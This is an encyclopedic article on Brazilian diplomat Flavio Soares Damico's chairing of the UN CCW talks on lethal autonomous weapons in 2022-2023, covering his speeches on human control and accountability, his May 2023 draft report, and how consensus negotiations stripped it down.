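# Flavio Soares Damico's public statements on regulating autonomy in weapons systems

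## The Geneva talks and Damico's role as chair

Flavio Soares Damico is a Brazilian diplomat who chaired the United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2022 and 2023. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. UN documents call these weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. Governments have been discussing since 2014 whether they need their own rules and whether those rules should be in a treaty. As chair, Damico ran the discussions, summarized what delegations said, and issued the drafts from which they negotiated their reports.

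### The convention and the expert group

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. The convention contains only general provisions, and the bans and restrictions are in separate protocols, each for one kind of weapon. Protocol IV, for instance, prohibits blinding lasers, and Protocol V covers explosive remnants of war. Governments that want a treaty on autonomous weapons could therefore pursue a sixth protocol.

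Autonomous weapons came onto the CCW's agenda in 2013, when the parties told their chairperson to convene an informal meeting of experts. Digital Watch's online overview, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, lists three such meetings, in 2014, 2015 and 2016. At a review conference in 2016, the parties set up a standing body, the Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS (GGE on LAWS, or the Group). It first met in November 2017, and the UN transcript *6th Meeting* (2026) shows it was still at work that year.

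Any party to the CCW may take part in the Group of Governmental Experts, and 73 did in 2022. Although the name suggests a small panel of specialists, diplomats under instructions from their governments do most of the talking. Brazil's *Explanation of Vote on Draft Resolution L.56* (2023), a statement to the UN General Assembly, likewise says that the "so-called Group of Experts" works as an open-ended working group, attended by observer states, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and non-governmental organisations.

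When the CCW's parties renewed the Group's mandate in December 2021, they required it to "conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus". In the CCW, this means that a text is adopted without a vote if no state objects. A state that dislikes a text can let it through by staying silent, but any single state can block it. The advantage of the rule is that every party, including the military powers most likely to build these weapons, has acquiesced to any text the Group adopts. The drawback was clear before Damico became chair. According to Digital Watch, the 2020 round ended in April 2021 without an agreed substantive report, and later in 2021 the Group could not agree even on how to describe its own deliberations. Both times, a chair's summary replaced agreed conclusions.

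States had to reach agreement under this rule from widely different positions. The GGE on LAWS's *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) lists options ranging from a legally binding instrument, meaning a treaty or protocol that obliges the states that join it, through a non-binding document and a clarification of existing law, to no further legal measures. That year's ten working papers cover much the same range. Eleven states, including Argentina and the Philippines, proposed a draft Protocol VI, while the United States, the United Kingdom and four allies submitted a paper of principles and good practices.

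### Four terms

Three rules of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, matter most for autonomous weapons. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Precautions in attack are the feasible steps, such as verifying a target, that commanders must take to spare civilians. The Group has accepted since 2017 that IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons, but its members disagree about whether IHL is enough. The ICRC (2026) argues that IHL already restricts these weapons but leaves questions open. It wants new binding rules against the most unacceptable kinds, but not a ban on all of them.

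"Meaningful human control" is the demand that people keep enough understanding of, and influence over, a weapon's use of force. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), it entered the CCW discussions in 2013. *Convergences in state positions on human control* (2023), a paper by Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty, explains that sensor processing determines the specific object, time and place of an attack, so the person who switched the weapon on may not know any of them. The campaign therefore concludes that humans must keep control over what counts as a target and over how long and where the system operates. How much control is "meaningful" remains in dispute, and some governments prefer to speak of human judgement.

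The two-tier approach is a proposal for states to prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot be used in accordance with international humanitarian law and regulate the rest. A weapon that picks its own targets and that no operator can supervise or stop would fall in the first tier. A ship's gun that automatically fires on incoming missiles within a set zone, and that the crew can switch off, would ordinarily fall in the second. Rules for that tier might limit what a weapon can target and how long and where it operates.

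In a legal review, a state checks whether it can use a weapon lawfully before deciding to adopt it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the protocol to conduct these reviews. Each state runs the review itself and need not publish the result, so two states can examine similar weapons by different standards.

### A trade negotiator in the chair

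Damico had worked on agriculture and trade before he chaired the Geneva talks. In *Relatório*, a summary of Damico's career for the Brazilian Senate's foreign relations committee, Senator Chico Rodrigues (2024) describes him as an economist, born in Rio Grande do Sul in 1960, who entered the diplomatic service in 1987. He headed the foreign ministry's division for agriculture and commodities from 2004 to 2008, served at Brazil's mission to the World Trade Organization until 2011, and later became ambassador in Singapore and then in Asunción. According to CEBRI's *International Advisory Board*, a profile by a Brazilian foreign policy institute, he was responsible for agriculture in the Doha round of trade talks. This was relevant preparation for the Geneva talks. Like them, the World Trade Organization works by consensus, so he had spent years in negotiations that one unwilling member could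 hold up.

In 2022 Brazil made Damico its Special Representative to the Conference on Disarmament, the standing forum in Geneva for negotiating arms control treaties. The Conference is separate from the CCW, but many governments send the same diplomats to both. On 11 February 2022 the CCW parties designated him chair of the Group by consensus, using a written silence procedure in which a proposal takes effect unless someone objects by a deadline.

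Damico chaired two sessions of the Geneva talks in 2022, on 7–11 March and 25–29 July, and two in 2023, on 6–10 March and 15–19 May. The International Committee of the Red Cross greeted him as the "returning Chair" at the March 2023 session (*Autonomous weapons represent urgent humanitarian priority today*, 2023).

Damico chaired the Group of Governmental Experts in 2022–2023, the dates Brazil (2025) gives for its presidency of the Group in a paper for the CCW parties. Some secondary sources start his term a year early, including *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which gives it as 2021–2023. That cannot be right, because Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2021), a log kept by a disarmament programme that follows the talks, lists Ambassador Marc Pecsteen of Belgium as chair on 2 December 2021.

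Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands took over as chair for the 2024 sessions. Damico left Geneva later that year to become ambassador to Ecuador. The Senate approved his nomination on 14 August, and the official gazette published his appointment a week later (Senado Federal, *Mensagem (SF) n° 24, de 2024*, 2024).

### What a chair may and may not do

The Group borrows its rules of procedure from the CCW's review conferences. Damico's actions as chair show how much discretion those rules allow. He submitted the provisional agenda and the programme of work, and he called informal meetings on six days between the two sessions of 2022. He began earlier in 2023, when, according to Varella (2023) in *CCW Report, Vol. 11, No. 1*, he convened an online consultation on 20 February and explained how he planned to structure the March session.

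As chair, Damico could not make decisions for the Group. Even the agenda needed its consent. The Group spent the last three days of its March 2022 session in informal meetings and adopted that year's agenda only on 25 July, at the start of the second session. Russia's objections, which shaped much of that year, are discussed with Damico's drafts. In March 2023, some delegations said they worried that consultations between sessions might replace the Group's formal work. Damico acknowledged the concern, then announced two more consultations.

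Damico's greatest influence as chair came through the chair's draft, the version of the Group's report that the chair issues for negotiation. The draft determines which sentences the states will argue about. In July 2022 the Group spent four of its five days on the draft report. The chair does not control how the states then change the text. On the last day the Group adopted a revised version "as orally amended", which means that delegations were still changing the wording in the room.

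By diplomatic custom, a chair also does not argue for his own country. Brazil's delegation can do that, while the chair speaks for the proceedings as a whole. Diplomats in this position usually say which role they are speaking in, as in den Bosch did when he briefed a UN meeting "in my capacity as Chair" (*IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*). Damico's two roles were not fully separate, however. He remained a serving Brazilian ambassador, and his closest aide as chair, whom he thanked as his "right hand", came from Brazil's mission in Geneva. Brazil also reported on his appointment in a national statement to the General Assembly in October 2022. A chair is unlikely to contradict his government in public, and if he says little about a question, that is weak evidence that he has no opinion on it.

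### Telling his views from other people's

Most of what a chair says is about other people's views. *Closing Remarks of the Chair* (Damico, 2023), the speech with which Damico ended the session of 6–10 March 2023, includes both delegations' views and his own. "Many delegations supported" arranging the debate around the two-tier approach, he told the Group, while some remained sceptical. This summary is good evidence of governments' positions that week, but no evidence that Damico favoured the approach. In the next paragraph, which opens with "I believe", he gives his own view that the dispute is harder to settle because delegations lack a common understanding of which weapons they are talking about. He later presents another group of ideas as his own, labelling them "suggestions by the Chair".

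The labels are useful but need careful reading. "I believe" can introduce a remark about the meeting rather than a view on weapons, as when Damico found the engagement on one topic "particularly energetic". A suggestion from the chair may be something he wanted, or only something he thought delegations might accept. He described his own suggestions as an attempt to unlock difficulties that delegations had identified, which fits the second reading at least as well as the first. With phrases such as "there seems to be an increasing understanding that", he reports a trend that he alone has identified. These statements are best taken as his own judgement that the delegations' opinions are converging. He warned that the assessment was "brief and imperfect", and asked for patience from any delegation that did not find its views in it.

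The chair's drafts and the Group's adopted reports reflect Damico's own views less directly. He wrote the drafts to win agreement, so a sentence in one shows what he thought every party could accept, and an omission may mean only that he expected an objection. The adopted reports are the work of the whole Group. The 2022 report affirms that a state bears international responsibility for its wrongful acts, including any that involve autonomous weapons, but this is the position of all the parties present, and Damico's share in the wording is hard to isolate.

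Brazilian national statements express the government's policy, whoever reads them out, so they cannot be treated as Damico's own. In January 2023, for example, Brazil told the Conference on Disarmament that other forums also had difficulty reaching consensus (Brazil, 2023). Damico, who represented Brazil there and chaired a body with the same problem, may well have agreed.

Speeches and interviews outside the Group would be a useful check, since he would not have had to keep delegations together. No interview with him about autonomous weapons appears to be available, and although Rodrigues credits him with some published articles, the career summary does not give their subjects. His main speech outside the Group was at a Senate hearing in August 2024. According to the stenographic record, the Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024), he talked about Ecuador, including drug trafficking,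 tariffs, banana pests and direct flights, and autonomous weapons did not come up. He also described the foreign ministry's working method as one of "incremental evolution", in which diplomats build on what their predecessors learned, but he was explaining his plans for an embassy, not how he had run the Group.

The record therefore consists mostly of drafts and remarks he made as chair. Some of the remarks exist only as audio, including those from the Group's meeting of 19 May 2023, the last day he presided. The UN Office at Geneva indexes these on an archive page titled *2022 Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on emerging technologies* (2023), which covers the 2023 meeting despite its title. His closing speech of March 2023 is the only written text in which he discusses each topic at length and marks some of the opinions as his own.

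## What Damico said about human control and accountability

In his closing speech of 10 March 2023, Damico told the Group that the "possibility of curtailing human agency" sets autonomous weapons apart from all others. He did not attribute the claim to any delegation. The claim does not refer to speed, lethality or artificial intelligence, and it explains why he connected human control with IHL, which sets out what people must weigh before they attack. People who launch a weapon without knowing what it will hit, or when, have little basis for making that judgment.

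Two days earlier, in remarks that Stop Killer Robots recorded, Damico had said that human involvement should ensure that the use of the weapons complies with international law, that humans remain responsible, and that the weapons operate within a responsible chain of command. He presented these three purposes as coming from the Group's past sessions. In each, human control is a means to another end, so a government can accept them without agreeing that human control has value in itself.

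### Control that depends on context

Damico reported that delegations disagreed in March about how much human involvement the law requires. Some treated it as a condition of lawful use, and others as only one element. But he saw "an increasing understanding" that human involvement is not a "binding, fixed concept" but depends on context, and that people can exercise judgement "in specific phases of the weapon's lifecycle".

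On this view, different weapons need different kinds of control. A ship's gun crew can watch a screen and switch the gun off, but the operator of a weapon that flies beyond radio range can't, so they have to exercise control earlier, by choosing the target type, area and flight time. In a passage that Stop Killer Robots quotes, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the Red Cross similarly say that where one kind of control is inadequate, others may become more important.

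Not every government shared this understanding. Switzerland told the March session that "differences in mere terminology" now mattered less and that the discussion was moving towards concrete measures, which fits Damico's reading. But Algeria had said in 2021 that human control must be permanent throughout a weapon's life cycle, and the African Group had called it a legal standard in 2018. By contrast, *Taking on the War-Builders* (Acheson, 2023) reports that Israel told the March session that IHL contains no obligation to keep human control. Damico may have meant only "rigid" by "binding". If he meant "legally required", many delegations would have disagreed.

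Some delegations worried that such a flexible idea of control was too vague. Damico replied that the Group could "somewhat" ease the concern by adding language to "operationalize and define the concept" and specify what "adequate control" means. He offered no definition but suggested what one might include. Delegations often mentioned "timely intervention and deactivation" as an adequate form of control, he said, and the Group could also discuss limits on use, scope, time and space. With such language, states could debate specific limits, such as how long a weapon may search, instead of which adjective to put before "control", though they would still have to agree on those limits.

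### Commitments in place of prohibitions

Damico made his main proposal to get past a dispute over the two-tier approach. The Group would have to determine which systems or functions cannot comply with IHL in order to prohibit them. Some delegations resisted, warning that a ban would stigmatize emerging technologies and lacked a clear technical basis.

Since delegations also lacked a common understanding of the weapons, Damico suggested that states instead make a commitment about their own conduct, namely "not to develop and use systems whose operations humans cannot control or supervise". In brackets, he equated these with fully autonomous, uncontrollable or unacceptable systems. The aim was to prevent states from developing systems that, by their nature, nobody could use in accordance with IHL.

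For all other autonomous weapons, states would commit to limits on the types of targets, the duration of the operation, the geographic scope and the scale of use. They would also commit to intervening and deactivating the weapon in time, through control or supervision suited to the context. Damico added measures against unintended bias and against automation bias, which is operators' tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

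Much of this changes only the wording, because a state that promises never to develop or use a weapon is in the same position as a state under a ban if the promise has the same legal force. Disarmament treaties already take this form. For example, each party to the 1997 Mine Ban Convention undertakes never to use anti-personnel mines. France (2024) later combined the promise and the ban, proposing that states "undertake to renounce and prohibit" autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL.

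The new wording still needs a definition, because someone would have to decide which weapons are impossible to control. Damico contrasted his commitment with a ban on a category of systems "based on its characteristics", but being impossible to control is also a characteristic.

In substance, the change affects who must follow the rule and how binding it is. Under the two-tier approach, as Damico summarized it, systems incompatible with IHL are illegal "ipso facto", which is a claim about the law for every state, whereas a commitment adds duties only for the states that make it. Damico did not say whether he meant a treaty obligation or a political promise, and left the "best configuration of the framework" to the parties. Supporters of a treaty could therefore read his proposal as a draft article, and opponents could read it as a declaration. This made the proposal easier to discuss but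 did not address the Group's largest disagreement.

### Responsibility and legal reviews

Damico expected the Group to reach some conclusions on accountability that year. He said the delegations' statements and proposals "reinforce my feeling that we can find consensual language". There is reason to discount this optimism a little, because only 20 speakers spoke on responsibility, the fewest for any of the six topics, compared with 57 on the characterization of the weapons. The low number may mean that few states objected, but Damico guessed that numbers fell during the week partly because delegates were exhausted.

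He was building on the 2022 conclusion of the GGE on LAWS that states are responsible for their wrongful acts, including any that involve autonomous weapons. That conclusion closely follows the wording of Article 1 of the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, so governments conceded nothing by accepting it. The Group added that both states and the humans who plan and conduct attacks must comply with IHL.

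The rule on state responsibility helps only once somebody has established that a state committed a wrongful act, and autonomy may make that harder. Damico proposed that the Group examine how the peculiarities of these weapons "could entail the evasion of responsibility". He gave no examples, but one would be an autonomous weapon hitting an ambulance. The commander might say that nobody chose the ambulance, the manufacturer that the software met its specification, and the government that it could not have foreseen the error. Minor (2023) describes a more gradual problem in *Written Evidence (AIW0017)*, a submission to a House of Lords committee. As weapons search larger areas for longer, people make legal judgements with less and less understanding of what the weapons will strike, where and when.

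Some proposals already included mechanisms for assessing compliance, reporting violations and ensuring prosecutions. Damico said he would look through them for measures that could achieve consensus.

Every proposal from 2022 and 2023 stressed the importance of legal reviews. Damico repeated some delegations' description of the topic as "low-hanging fruit", though he thought it was not ready yet. States still disagreed about whether to conduct reviews at their own discretion or under international standards and oversight. They also had to discuss when a weapon needs a new review, which matters for any system whose software changes after the army has bought it.

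Damico suggested starting with voluntary exchanges of best practice, from which "an eventual common standard would emanate naturally". This could work for states that want to review weapons properly but lack experience, since they could copy the tests that others use. It would work less well for the states with the most advanced weapons. Damico accepted that sharing must respect "national security concerns and proprietary rights", and a military that prefers secrecy could cite either as a reason not to share. Under a voluntary scheme, other governments would have no way to find out how strict its reviews were.

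### The draft of May 2023

Damico included these ideas in his 6 May 2023 draft of the CCW *Report of the 2023 session of the Group of Governmental Experts*. Paragraph 19 covers weapons that, once activated, can "identify, select, track, and apply force to targets, without further human intervention".

The commitment on uncontrollable weapons changed when it became paragraph 20. Under paragraph 20, states must not deploy or use an autonomous weapon if its "effects in attacks cannot be anticipated and controlled" as IHL requires in the circumstances. In March, Damico's test was whether humans can control or supervise a weapon's operations. The May test is about effects, so a weapon that nobody can recall may pass if the people launching it know what it will hit. The rule also no longer covers development, although the same paragraph requires states to observe IHL when they develop these weapons.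 Damico had replaced prohibitions with commitments in March, but "must not" is the language of prohibition, though it applies to particular uses and does not outlaw a category of weapon. The rule would not have been law, because the Group's reports are not treaties.

Paragraph 21 lists measures that make a weapon's effects easier to anticipate and control, including self-destruct mechanisms, procedures for trained operators to activate or deactivate functions, and limits on targets, duration, area and scale. States must also ensure that the system is sufficiently predictable, reliable, understandable, explainable and traceable.

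Damico seems to have taken wording from both sides of the treaty dispute. The Stop Killer Robots survey quotes the phrase "control, limit, or otherwise affect the duration, geographical scope, and scale" from draft articles by the United States and five allies, who preferred good practices to a treaty. It also quotes the State of Palestine, a sponsor of the 2022 roadmap towards a new protocol, listing the same five qualities, from predictable to traceable. Palestine said a system needed them "in order to be used with meaningful human control", but Damico listed them without that purpose.

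Neither "meaningful human control" nor "human control" appears in the draft's conclusions. The consensus rule is a likely reason, since Israel denied that IHL requires human control and could have blocked the report on its own. The conclusions also omit the definition of "adequate control". Paragraph 22 requires only that human-machine interaction be consistent with international law, which adds nothing to existing obligations.

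The draft keeps much of the substance in different words. Stop Killer Robots' *Convention on Conventional Weapons runs out of road* (2023) credits it with "prohibitions centred on human control", while noting that it fell short of legal rules. But without the phrase, human control is no longer a separate duty, and states must maintain it only as far as compliance with IHL requires.

Paragraph 24 deals with accountability. States should operate the weapons within a responsible chain of command and control, and design them so that responsibility for the consequences can be attributed to individuals and states. They should also train users, maintain laws for assigning individual responsibility, and have mechanisms for reporting and investigating incidents. These measures partly answer Damico's question about evasion, because states would have to prepare for an investigation before anything went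 wrong. However, the paragraph uses "should", which is weaker than the "must" in paragraphs 20 and 21.

Under paragraph 25, legal reviews must seek to assess whether forces can use a weapon lawfully, and exchanges of best practice "could enhance" these assessments. The text does not include Damico's eventual common standard. Paragraphs 26 to 28 cover risk assessment, including automation bias, bias in artificial intelligence, and ethics reviews during research and development.

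### The draft applied to an invented case

Suppose an army launches a small munition that searches a set area for radar emitters for 30 minutes. When a signal matches a profile in its memory, the munition dives on the source without an operator's approval. If it finds nothing, it destroys itself. This example is hypothetical, but real weapons are similar. Minor (2023), in *Laws for LAWS*, describes loitering munitions that stay over a target area and can automatically attack the objects they detect, and explains that the stored target profile may be a radar signature.

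Under paragraph 20, whether the launch is legal depends on where it happens. Over open desert, where recent reconnaissance has found two air-defence radars and no other transmitters, the commander can anticipate the effects and control them by choosing the boundary. Over a port, the munition might detect a ferry's navigation radar. If the profile does not distinguish the ferry from a warship, or the commander does not know whether it does, the army must not launch there, but it may keep the munition and use it elsewhere.

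The boundary, the 30-minute limit, the self-destruct mechanism and the restriction to radar emitters are all measures of the kind paragraph 21 lists. The army must also assess how the munition will perform in the expected conditions, for instance when civilian radars transmit on similar frequencies. Thirty minutes may be far too long in a port where a ship arrives every ten minutes, even if it is short in the desert. The draft sets no figures, and the words "where appropriate" let states choose the measures.

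Paragraph 23 requires that the people responsible be able, "where feasible", to interrupt, disable or otherwise control the munition after launch as necessary to comply with IHL. If the munition has no radio link, the army could argue that this is not feasible. The draft does not specify whether "feasible" refers to what the designers could have built or to the munition as built. Under the second reading, a manufacturer can remove the duty by leaving out the radio.

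Even with a link, control would be limited. According to the ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics*, a supervising operator needs awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene and a mechanism for doing so. An operator who saw a ferry approaching could call off the search, but could probably do nothing in the last seconds of the dive.

If the munition hit the ferry, then under paragraph 24 the army should be able to identify the officer who ordered the launch and show that the officer had learned which signals trigger an attack, and it should investigate the strike. If the officer ignored the ferry timetable, responsibility is fairly clear. If engineers had wrongly assured the officer that the profile excluded civilian radars, the inquiry would lead to the people who designed or reviewed the weapon, but the draft does not specify which of them must answer for the strike.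 Under the 2022 conclusion, the state's own responsibility would depend on whether the strike was a wrongful act.

### Whether the March commitment would cover real weapons

Damico's March commitment resembles a French proposal that campaigners had already attacked. France wanted to prohibit "fully" autonomous weapons, which France (2024) describes as operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. Acheson reports that Article 36, a non-profit organisation, called this a "fantastical and unhelpful basis for boundary definition". On Acheson's account, the ban would cover nothing except perhaps weapons that other machines build and deploy, because people develop every weapon and people in a chain of command deploy it. SIPRI (2020) likewise expects that autonomy "will never completely displace humans from decision making", but is concerned about the growing distance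 between a human decision to use force and the consequences.

The word "supervise" alone does not answer this objection, because France (2021) had already defined fully autonomous systems as able to act "without any form of human supervision". A more important difference is that Damico's test does not mention the chain of command. If an officer properly orders a launch but then cannot follow or stop the weapon, that weapon is outside the French category but might be included in Damico's.

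Whether it does depends on how one reads "cannot control or supervise". If the phrase covers only weapons that humans can neither control nor supervise, the radar munition without a radio link is not forbidden, because its users controlled it in advance by setting the area and the time. Most real weapons would be permitted for the same reason, and Article 36's objection would succeed. If the phrase covers any weapon that humans cannot supervise, the munition is forbidden even over empty desert, which military powers would hardly have accepted.

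The narrow reading is more natural in English and fits Damico's aim of preventing systems that "by their very nature" cannot comply with IHL. According to Acheson's summary, Russia used a similar standard in March to argue that all highly autonomous weapons might be lawful in some circumstances. But elsewhere in the speech, Damico described fully autonomous weapons as those that "by design do not allow human intervention", which would include a munition without a radio. The objection therefore applies to the most likely meaning of his words, though they also allow a broader one.

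Campaigners proposed bans that would cover more real weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *Regulating autonomy* (2021) would ban systems that set their own goals, systems whose conditions for applying force can change during use, and systems whose functioning nobody can explain. Article 36's *Considerations on the development of an international legal instrument on autonomous weapons* (2024) would instead ban any system that does not allow users to meet their duties. Users must understand the weapon, evaluate the place of use, and limit the duration and area of use enough to apply the law. This ban would probably cover a radar munition that rewrote its own target profile in flight, even if an officer had ordered the launch.

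Damico's May draft is less vulnerable to the objection than his March speech. Real weapons can have effects that their users cannot anticipate, so paragraph 20 would apply to them. Paragraph 21 also connects the limits on use with that test, much as Article 36 connects its duties with its ban. But the draft does not identify any type of weapon that would always fail the test. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) raises a related problem, that the Group's later negotiating text includes duties on human control without making clear that a lack of control warrants a prohibition.

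The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) liked much of Damico's draft and criticized most sharply the report that the Group adopted instead. In *Autonomous weapons* (2023), the ICRC welcomed the description of the weapons in paragraph 19, which matched its own and had wide support among states. But it regretted that the Group had dropped the requirement, supported by most delegations, that systems be predictable and explainable.

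The Red Cross recommends stricter rules than the draft does. It wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly and unpredictable ones, such as those that "learn" targets during use. It would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, and only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. Under those rules, the army in the invented case could not launch its munition over the port even if the target profile were perfect.

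## Seeking agreement step by step, and what became of his drafts

Damico worked the same way in both years. He invited governments to submit written proposals, had the Group compare them topic by topic, held informal online meetings between the two sessions, and then drafted a report from the points where the proposals overlapped.

According to Varella's *Report on the GGE Virtual Informal Consultation* (2023), Damico announced that in March 2023 delegations would first present their proposals, then discuss how these related to each other, and finally comment on common themes. They had fifteen proposals to work with, ten from 2022 and five new ones.

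At the end of that session Damico read out the number of speakers on each topic: 57 on the characterization of the weapons, 44 on IHL, 29 on human control and ethics, 20 on responsibility, 39 on legal reviews and 22 on risk mitigation. He guessed that the numbers fell because the subject became more specific and the delegates more tired, and he concluded that characterization, IHL and legal reviews "mobilized" them most. Tiredness can't be the whole explanation, since legal reviews came fifth and had almost twice as many speakers as responsibility, which came fourth. The counts are also a poor guide to agreement. Characterization and legal reviews both had many speakers, but he thought a common definition was out of reach for the time being and legal reviews were nearly ripe for agreement.

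He therefore left definitions for later. He said most delegations felt that the lack of a working definition should not stop them from discussing other matters. The UN secretariat collected the competing definitions in a paper that UNODA (2023) lists as a "non-exhaustive compilation". Postponing definitions allowed the talks to continue but, as he had acknowledged, made the dispute over prohibitions harder to settle.

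He told the Group, "We have reasons to be optimistic for the future," and then agreed with delegates who had warned that "the devil is in the details". He ended by saying of his own record, "if I am to make mistakes, let us hope that they are new mistakes". He didn't say what the earlier mistakes were, but he changed the timetable. The first version of the 2022 draft in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2022 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) is dated 25 July, the day the session opened. In 2023 he said that "March builds May" and promised to share parts of the draft before the online meetings of 20 April and 2 May. He finished the whole text nine days before the May session. The extra time was useful because diplomats need instructions from their capitals before they can accept new wording.

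Drafting from the overlap is difficult under the consensus rule because most states agree on much more than all of them do. Boulanin, in *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, sorts the ten proposals of 2022 into two groups. Seven were based on the premise that the weapons need new limits. In the other three, the United Kingdom, a group led by the United States, and Russia treated IHL as sufficient and proposed voluntary measures. States agreed across all ten proposals that nobody may use a weapon that cannot comply with IHL, which is already the law.

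### The sessions of 2022

The March 2022 session opened eleven days after Russia invaded Ukraine, and most delegations condemned the invasion on the first day. Russia asked the Group to postpone the meeting, complaining of discrimination because sanctions had kept some of its experts from flying directly from Moscow to Geneva. *We will not weaponise our way out of horror* (Acheson, 2022) reports that Switzerland replied that it had no travel restrictions against Russian officials. The United Kingdom added that pandemic rules had kept its own delegation away from the review conference of December 2021, but that it had not held up the conference.

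Russia still blocked the agenda, and two of the five days went by. Boulanin credits Damico with ending the deadlock by turning the session into an informal meeting, to which the normal rules of procedure do not apply. Acheson writes that Russia allowed substantive discussion only in informal mode and insisted on switching off the webcast, which is compatible with Boulanin's account. The change made three days of discussion possible, in which delegations examined three proposals and a list of guiding questions from Damico, but nobody outside the room could follow the discussion.

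Damico reportedly compared the Group that month to a dog chasing its tail, which would be his bluntest known comment on the talks. The only source appears to be *Should We Be Optimistic About the Recent UN Talks on Killer Robots?*, a PassBlue opinion essay by two Brazilian researchers. It attributes the comparison to "the chairman" without a date, a direct quotation or a reference. If he made the remark between Wednesday and Friday, when the webcast was off, there may be no public recording.

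The informal meetings between the sessions were organised by topic. Acheson and Pytlak (2022), for example, report in *Autonomous weapons and questions of ethics, control, and accountability* that those on 1 and 3 June dealt with human control, ethics and accountability. Damico produced the July draft from these exchanges and the written proposals. According to Boulanin, paragraphs 17 and 18 contained limits and requirements for the design and use of the weapons, paragraph 19 explained what compliance with IHL requires of the people involved, and paragraph 20 covered state responsibility. The ICRC found that the draft recognised that some autonomous weapons must never be used and that states must control and limit the rest.

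Most delegations engaged with the text, but they wanted to change it in opposite ways. Damico told them that "criticism came from two different wings", one that wanted stronger language and one that wanted something "more liberal". On the first wing, Ireland warned that saying "weapons that are illegal are illegal" would satisfy neither the Group's mandate nor the public (Acheson, 2022, *Mitigating risk means prohibiting autonomous weapon systems*). Pakistan objected that measures to reduce risk gave the impression that armies could use these weapons lawfully, which nobody had yet established. On the other wing, Russia told the Group on the opening day that it saw no basis for "restrictive regimes" (Acheson, 2022, *Potential convergence confronts persistent obstinance at the GGE on autonomous weapons*).

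Procedure took up much of the remaining time, and Russia was not the only cause. Article 36's *Continued CCW failure makes an alternative process on autonomous weapons more likely* (2022) complains that Norway, the Netherlands, Germany and four other states spent half a day on a proposal to name the CCW as the only forum for discussing the issue. On 28 July the Group argued about how to describe its March session. Russia wanted the report to record that nobody had objected to the informal format, and that the only substantive discussions of the year took place on 25 and 26 July (Acheson 2022, in *Denial cannot stop the reality of momentum*). It got much of this. The report the GGE on LAWS adopted calls the 9–11 March meetings informal without explaining why, and dates the discussion of the proposals to 25 and 26 July, though it does list the online meetings.

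On the last day Damico negotiated with individual delegations in private. At 17:15, less than an hour before the scheduled end, he returned with a new text. Stop Killer Robots' *Russia leads an assault on progress at UN discussions* (2022) describes it as "devoid of any substance". It omitted the sections on prohibitions and regulations, as well as a previously agreed reference to the weapons' risks. The meeting moved to a room without interpreters or cameras, where Russia demanded that civil society leave. Thirteen states, including the United States, Pakistan and Chile, spoke against the demand, and Damico refused it. Russia then opposed any further amendment, even to correct grammar. The states accepted the remaining text at 22:00.

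Only the sentence on state responsibility clearly survived from the draft's main paragraphs. The Group also agreed to "intensify" its consideration of proposals in 2023. Article 36 thought it unlikely that Brazil would want to chair the Group again after such a year, but Damico stayed on as chair.

### The last night of 2023

His May 2023 draft received more open support. According to Stop Killer Robots, 52 states endorsed it in a joint statement, and others called it a minimum. Sri Lanka described it as "a good basis to commence our work" (Permanent Mission of Sri Lanka, 2023).

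The decisive talks again took place in private, and this time they lasted longer. After the formal meeting closed at 18:00 on Thursday 18 May, Damico invited selected states to an informal one, which continued throughout Friday. He reopened the formal meeting at 17:50, ten minutes before its scheduled end, and then returned to informal talks. As in 2022, Russia asked for the observers to leave and many states objected, but this time Damico ruled that they had to go. The exclusion covered observer states and international organisations as well as campaigners, according to Article 36's *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles* (2023). The states adopted the report at about one in the morning.

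None of these accounts gives Damico's reasons. The scheduled time had run out, and he may have feared that a long quarrel over who could attend would leave him without a report, but that is a guess. Stop Killer Robots blames "militarised States" for stripping the draft, which fits the positions those states had taken in public. But its staff had been excluded from the room, and there is no recording to show which delegation asked for which deletion.

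Damico may have commented on the outcome. The programme in UN Web TV's *10th Meeting, 2nd Session Group of Governmental Experts* (2023) lists "final remarks and observations by the Chair" for the Friday afternoon, but this shows only that the organisers had planned such remarks, and the page has no transcript. The video runs for just under three hours, and the report was adopted some seven hours after the scheduled end of the meeting, so the video probably does not include anything he said after the adoption.

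### The May draft and the adopted report

Damico's draft prohibited states from deploying or using an autonomous weapon whose effects they could not anticipate and control. Under the adopted report, they must not use autonomous weapons "if they are incapable of being used in compliance with international humanitarian law". This prohibition no longer covers deployment or depends on whether states can anticipate and control a weapon's effects. The adopted wording is close to the sentence that Ireland had warned against a year earlier, and Stop Killer Robots calls it "a meaningless tautology".

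The draft would forbid a commander from launching the hypothetical radar-seeking munition over a busy port, but the adopted sentence would not, because the munition can be used lawfully elsewhere, such as over empty desert. The commander would still have to obey the ordinary rules on distinction and precautions, but the report would add nothing to them.

In Damico's draft, the development and deployment of a weapon "must include", where appropriate, measures that affect its targets, duration, area and scale. The adopted version, which the UN published in French as the GGE on LAWS's *Rapport du Groupe d'experts gouvernementaux sur les technologies émergentes* (2023), keeps these four subjects but only advises that states "should" limit them where necessary. It omits the draft's self-destruct mechanisms, its procedures for switching functions on and off, and its five required qualities, from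 predictability to traceability.

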